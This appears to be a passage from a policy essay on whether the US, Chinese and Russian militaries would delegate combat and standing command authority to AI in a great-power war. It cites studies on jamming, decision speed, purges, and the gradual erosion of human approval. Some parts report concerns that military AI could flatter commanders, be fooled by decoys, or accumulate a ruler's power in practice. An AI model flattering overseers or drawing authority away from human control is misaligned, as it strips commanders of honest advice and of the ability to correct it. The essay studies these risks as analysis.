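A drone pilot needs a video feed from the drone and a channel for sending commands, and a jammer floods both with noise. In a great-power war, each side would also attack the satellites that carry signals over long distances. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles on obstacles to military AI, some of which express doubt that China's People's Liberation Army could maintain communications in high-intensity combat. Both armies in Ukraine get around jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, but the cable reaches only a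 few tens of kilometres, and a war over Taiwan would send machines much further than that.

A commander can get around jamming by approving the whole mission before the link fails. If the commander chose the right area, time limit and targets at the start, nobody needs to contact the drones four hours later. But greater distances make missions longer, and the information behind the approval goes out of date. An uncrewed boat that travels 1,500 nautical miles at eight knots needs almost eight days to arrive. If it then waits a month for a target, the commander's information about civilian shipping will be more than five weeks old when it fires.

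Jamming would also hamper an AI commander. A system that ran every battery on the coast would need data from the radars and a channel to the launchers, and an enemy could cut those links as easily as it could cut a general's. An army that expects to lose its communications therefore has better reason to let separate units act alone within limits, as the US Army already does with human subordinates, than to put one system in charge of them all.

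### Speed

A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship 100 seconds after it appears over the horizon 30 kilometres away. A captain who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve ten in that time. Against forty missiles, the ship needs a system that fires by itself, and navies accepted this decades ago when they adopted the Phalanx gun.

Outside such emergencies, armies could save a lot of time before they needed to remove people from decisions. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A force could save most of that hour by loosening its procedures.

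Many decisions also depend on things that move slowly. Suppose a general takes ten minutes to decide which town should lose its interceptors, and the launchers then take six hours to move. An AI system that decided instantly would get them into place less than 3 per cent sooner.

Fast machines can also kill an army's own troops. Steckler describes a front in Ukraine where hundreds of drones and jammers operate at once, with frequent friendly fire and radio interference. Chinese experts in Bresnick's sample worried that unreliable AI would attack friendly forces. In a larger war, more friendly aircraft would share the same sky, and jamming could block the signals that identify them. A commander might therefore allow automatic fire over empty sea but not above a crowded front.

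Some Chinese military writers expect machine speed to matter for whole campaigns. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published in 2023. Some predicted that AI would first help commanders learn from past wars, then draft entire operational plans, and eventually dominate decisions in battle, and that only another AI might be able to defeat such a system. Others expected people to stay in charge for the foreseeable future. If the first group is right, small delays could add up, because a general who loses ten minutes on each of a hundred linked decisions falls more than sixteen hours behind.

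### Losses of trained people

Imagine an army that starts a war with 3,000 drone pilots, loses 10 per cent of them each month and trains 200 new ones a month. The number of pilots, *N*, falls until losses equal arrivals:

0.10 × *N* = 200, so *N* = 2,000

A third of the posts would then be empty, and commanders would want software that let each remaining pilot handle more drones. The military can't always train replacements in time. According to Steckler, US Army operators of larger drones need at least a year of training before they fly real missions.

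However, a country can expand its schools, as Ukraine did. Autonomous machines also need skilled people, and Steckler expects a large autonomous fleet to increase demand for engineers, maintainers and mission planners.

A shortage of pilots is a reason to automate flying, which an army can do while people still choose the targets. But it is a poor reason to automate command, because when a general dies, a deputy takes over, and a large army has many more colonels than posts for generals.

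### Expecting the other side to delegate first

A general who can't tell whether the enemy has delegated has to guess. Let *p* be the chance that it has. Let *a* be the benefit of delegating against an enemy that has done so, *b* the benefit against one that hasn't, and *c* the cost of the machines' mistakes. Delegating pays if:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *c*

If *a* is 10, *b* is 4 and *c* is 7, delegating is the better choice once the general thinks the enemy is more likely than not to have delegated. If *c* is 12, it is never the better choice, even if the general is certain the enemy has delegated. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a general to delegate only if the machines are already fairly reliable.

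Each side has reasons to overestimate how far the other has gone with military AI, and neither government can easily check. Most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's sample thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while American officials feared that China would overtake them. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the Chinese military, warned in The Washington Times (2025) that in a crisis, adversaries might misread which decisions China has left to AI and which people still control.

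Deception makes delegating authority to AI riskier. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers, smoke and cloaks that hide body heat. Drones that share software may all misidentify the same plywood launcher as a real one. An enemy that expects an army to delegate can prepare such tricks in advance, so the side that delegates first may end up worse off.

This premise also depends on officers responding to what a rival does, and the American officers in Lushenko's survey barely did. Their political leaders may be more easily alarmed.

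### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is the most detailed public assessment of which obstacles would survive a total war. It uses autonomous drones as a case study because they are among the hardest kinds of AI for a military to adopt. Steckler drew on personal experience, published evidence and interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, people in the defence industry and academics. The study sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups and considers what would happen to them if the United States began a total war tomorrow against an equal such as China.

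| Barrier | What it includes | Steckler's expectation in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Political obstacles | Congress, lobbying, public opposition | Among the first to fall |
| Bureaucratic processes | Purchasing rules and paperwork | Much faster |
| Cultural inertia | Attachment to familiar weapons and methods | A problem early on, then gives way |
| Testing and evaluation | Proof that a system works | Faster, but with a minimum standard of safety |
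| Technical problems | Perception, navigation, computing power | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Industrial challenges | Factories, parts, workers | Output rises, but some shortages last |
| Integration | Training, doctrine, airspace, maintenance | Stays hard, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Human approval of missions and force | Some steps speed up, but people keep approving the use of force in the near term |

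These are informed judgments, and the study doesn't measure how large each barrier is. Good precedents support some of the judgments. The United States set up a War Production Board with sweeping powers over industry within weeks of Pearl Harbor. On integration, Steckler cites the F-16s that Washington agreed to send Ukraine in May 2023. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, although air forces had been using the F-16 for decades.

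The industrial shortages are troubling because China, the most likely enemy, makes many of the parts. American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earth minerals, and China is on course to dominate the market for the simpler chips that drones use in large numbers. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States costs a hundred times more because American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons.

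Steckler warns that a transformation begun after a war starts may come too late. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, yet it rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing the tests and lost more of the planes to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Steckler argues that what a military has built, tested and practised with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise during one.

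That partly supports the sceptic's case, since an army that hasn't prepared to fight with autonomous weapons can't start quickly. But it also gives governments a reason to remove the obstacles in peacetime, as the Pentagon is doing with faster procurement and its planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The restraints could then be weak before a war begins.

The study is less reassuring about oversight than the table suggests. Steckler finds it hard to imagine military leaders losing their authority to approve force soon, but makes an exception for a conflict much larger and faster than any so far, in which few troops are in the line of fire. A war between the United States and China could come close to fitting that description. Headquarters software, unlike drones, needs no batteries or rare earths, and Steckler expects it to be easier to build and spread. An AI system with standing authority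 would mostly be software of that kind, even if it relied on drones to fight.

### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that better AI would make commanders more useful. They divide a decision into data, prediction (filling in missing information), judgment (deciding what matters and how much) and action.

At the port, the software may predict a 90 per cent chance that a track is a cruise missile. Suppose the missile is heading for an empty warehouse, the captain has six interceptors left, and a hospital ship will arrive in an hour. Deciding whether to use an interceptor to protect the warehouse requires judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for judgment to rise as prediction becomes easier, just as people buy more butter to go with their bread when bread gets cheaper.

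Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over some tasks. Machines should do well where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics. If the goal is clear but the data are poor, a military can automate the task but risks hitting the wrong target. If the data are good but the judgment is hard, as in intelligence and planning, people should use machines as aids. Strategy and command usually combine poor data with hard judgments, so Goldfarb and Lindsay leave those to people.

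A capable enemy will also try to make the software's abilities irrelevant. If software becomes good at finding tanks, the enemy may stop using tanks, hide among civilians, corrupt the data or try to split an alliance. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, while many others expect faster wars. They developed the argument further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

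The argument is dated in one respect. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about the machine learning of 2020, which they regarded as a tool for prediction. Today's models can also compare options, explain trade-offs and write plans, so the division between machine prediction and human judgment is less clear. Someone still has to decide what a war is for, but many smaller judgments could follow from that decision.

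Armies also don't always use human judgment where it would be valuable. A commander can't guide a drone whose communications are jammed, however good the commander's judgment is. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, an army that delegates the wrong decisions to AI will fight worse, but it may learn this only after delegating them.

They also say delegation makes sense when a commander can specify in advance what to do in each situation. One human judgment can then cover many cases, as happens in a mission with fixed limits. Delegation also lets a leader concentrate decisions at the top, which could appeal to a ruler who distrusts the officers in between.

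### Party control in China

The Chinese Communist Party holds that "the Party commands the gun". Only the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, may mobilise the PLA, and political officers share authority with military commanders. An AI system with standing authority would be a new armed power inside this structure, and the Party could not control it through promotion, intimidation or arrest, as it can with officers.

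Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a system at China's National Defence University that has supreme command in computer war games. Its makers confine it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its forces. The article also reports that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire. If so, China is restricting AI more tightly in command than in individual weapons.

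Official statements also favour human command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, ran a keyword search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles. The number explicitly giving human commanders final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share making this point grew only from just under 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Lim acknowledges that an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to endorse but can't show what officers think.

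Xi has left the PLA short of experienced commanders in peacetime. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its joint staff. By August the seven-seat commission had two members, Xi and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Washington-based Institute for the Study of War, concludes that the PLA rewards loyalty over competence.

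The PLA doubted its officers' competence before these purges. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Some PLA writers treat AI as a quick way to make up for a lack of combat experience, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026).

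In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argue that China's leaders don't fully trust the chain of command and may turn to AI to compensate for what they call a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Their earlier *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) found that the PLA had asked suppliers for AI for command, surveillance and targeting in 2023 and 2024. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) also thinks the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty, though PLA researchers consider such systems a long way off.

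A ruler who dismisses generals for fear that they will disobey has little reason to accept a machine that might disobey too. Xi would more plausibly want AI that carries out his orders with fewer officers in between. That would formally increase his authority, but it would also remove people who might refuse a bad order. If he came to rely on the system's advice, the system could gain much of his power in practice.

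### Obstacles the PLA describes

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of more than 100 Chinese military publications from January 2024 to July 2025, found practical worries much like the Pentagon's. The Chinese writers complained of officers who don't understand AI. They feared that enemies would plant false signals, maps and videos, and that machines would make mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody would notice. They also complained of too little real-world data. Some of the military's data was still on paper, China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, and experts in Bresnick's earlier sample pointed out that exercises lack the intensity of real combat.

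Party control also makes the data that military AI learns from less reliable. An officer who has seen superiors purged has a reason to exaggerate a unit's readiness, and software that learns from those reports will reproduce the exaggeration. Lim found well over a hundred PLA Daily articles that discussed AI alongside data integrity, but none that linked bad data to the purges. The problem is worst for systems that advise headquarters on readiness and supply, and much smaller for software that finds submarines from sensor data.

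According to the South China Morning Post, PLA Daily has also warned that AI may flatter commanders and confirm their prejudices. Bad data and flattery would make an AI adviser less useful, but leaders might still welcome it. A leader surrounded by frightened officers could easily mistake a machine's agreement for an independent opinion.

Researchers disagree on how much the PLA worries about losing control of AI. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or escalation, whereas Bresnick and Takagi found writers who raised these dangers. The three studies cover different years and publications, so it is unclear whether the concern has faded. Wang and colleagues also found no work specifically on making military AI "politically reliable", and suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it uses will be.

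### Russia

Much less evidence is available about Russia. ISW describes a Russian military full of "yes-men" that discourages people from reporting bad news. Officers who wait for orders from above are unlikely to give machines more freedom than they have themselves, and false reports would mislead software in Moscow as in Beijing. But Vladimir Putin has reason to distrust armed subordinates. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. A ruler could conclude that machines are less likely to turn on him. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a nuclear precedent, but there is no good public evidence that Russia plans to give an AI system lasting command of conventional forces.

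So the sceptic's argument doesn't depend on democracy. Authoritarian leaders guard their power closely, which gives them a strong reason of their own to refuse AI standing authority. But nobody else could stop them if they changed their minds. A US president who wanted to hand a campaign to AI would need cooperation from officials and officers, and would eventually have to face Congress, while in China it might be enough for the leader to trust the system.

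### A short war and a long one

In a war of a few weeks, each side would fight mostly with the weapons, software and training it already had. Only restraints that depend on an order or a setting could change in time. A deputy secretary could sign a waiver, a commander could enlarge the area that drones search, and a crew could switch to automatic fire. Delegation to AI for single missions would probably spread within days, first against missiles and drones and in places with few civilians or friendly troops.

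A government is unlikely to give an AI system formal standing authority in a war that short. It would have to trust the system to run a campaign that neither the system nor its staff had ever fought, while jamming disrupted the links the system needed. A panicked government might still try it, especially if such a system already existed and had performed well in exercises. It is more likely that officers at headquarters, under pressure, would check AI recommendations less.

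A war of several years would remove more of the obstacles. Factories could find substitutes for Chinese parts, sceptical officers would retire or die, and the software would build up a combat record. But militaries would also have time to discover its faults, train replacement pilots and take back authority, as the US Army did after the Patriot shoot-downs, and the enemy would have time to learn how to fool it. Whether militaries ended up ceding more authority would depend largely on how good the AI became, and AI is improving fast enough that the software in use at the end of such a war might be very different from what either side had at the start.

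The evidence therefore suggests that militaries would probably delegate authority to AI widely for bounded missions in a great-power war of any length. They would be unlikely to formally grant it standing authority in a short war, and less likely than not to do so in a long one. In a long war, AI is more likely to gain standing authority through temporary permissions that commanders keep renewing. By the third year, for example, the port's air-defence system might have fired without individual approval every day since the war began, and the captain's crew might never have operated the battery by hand.
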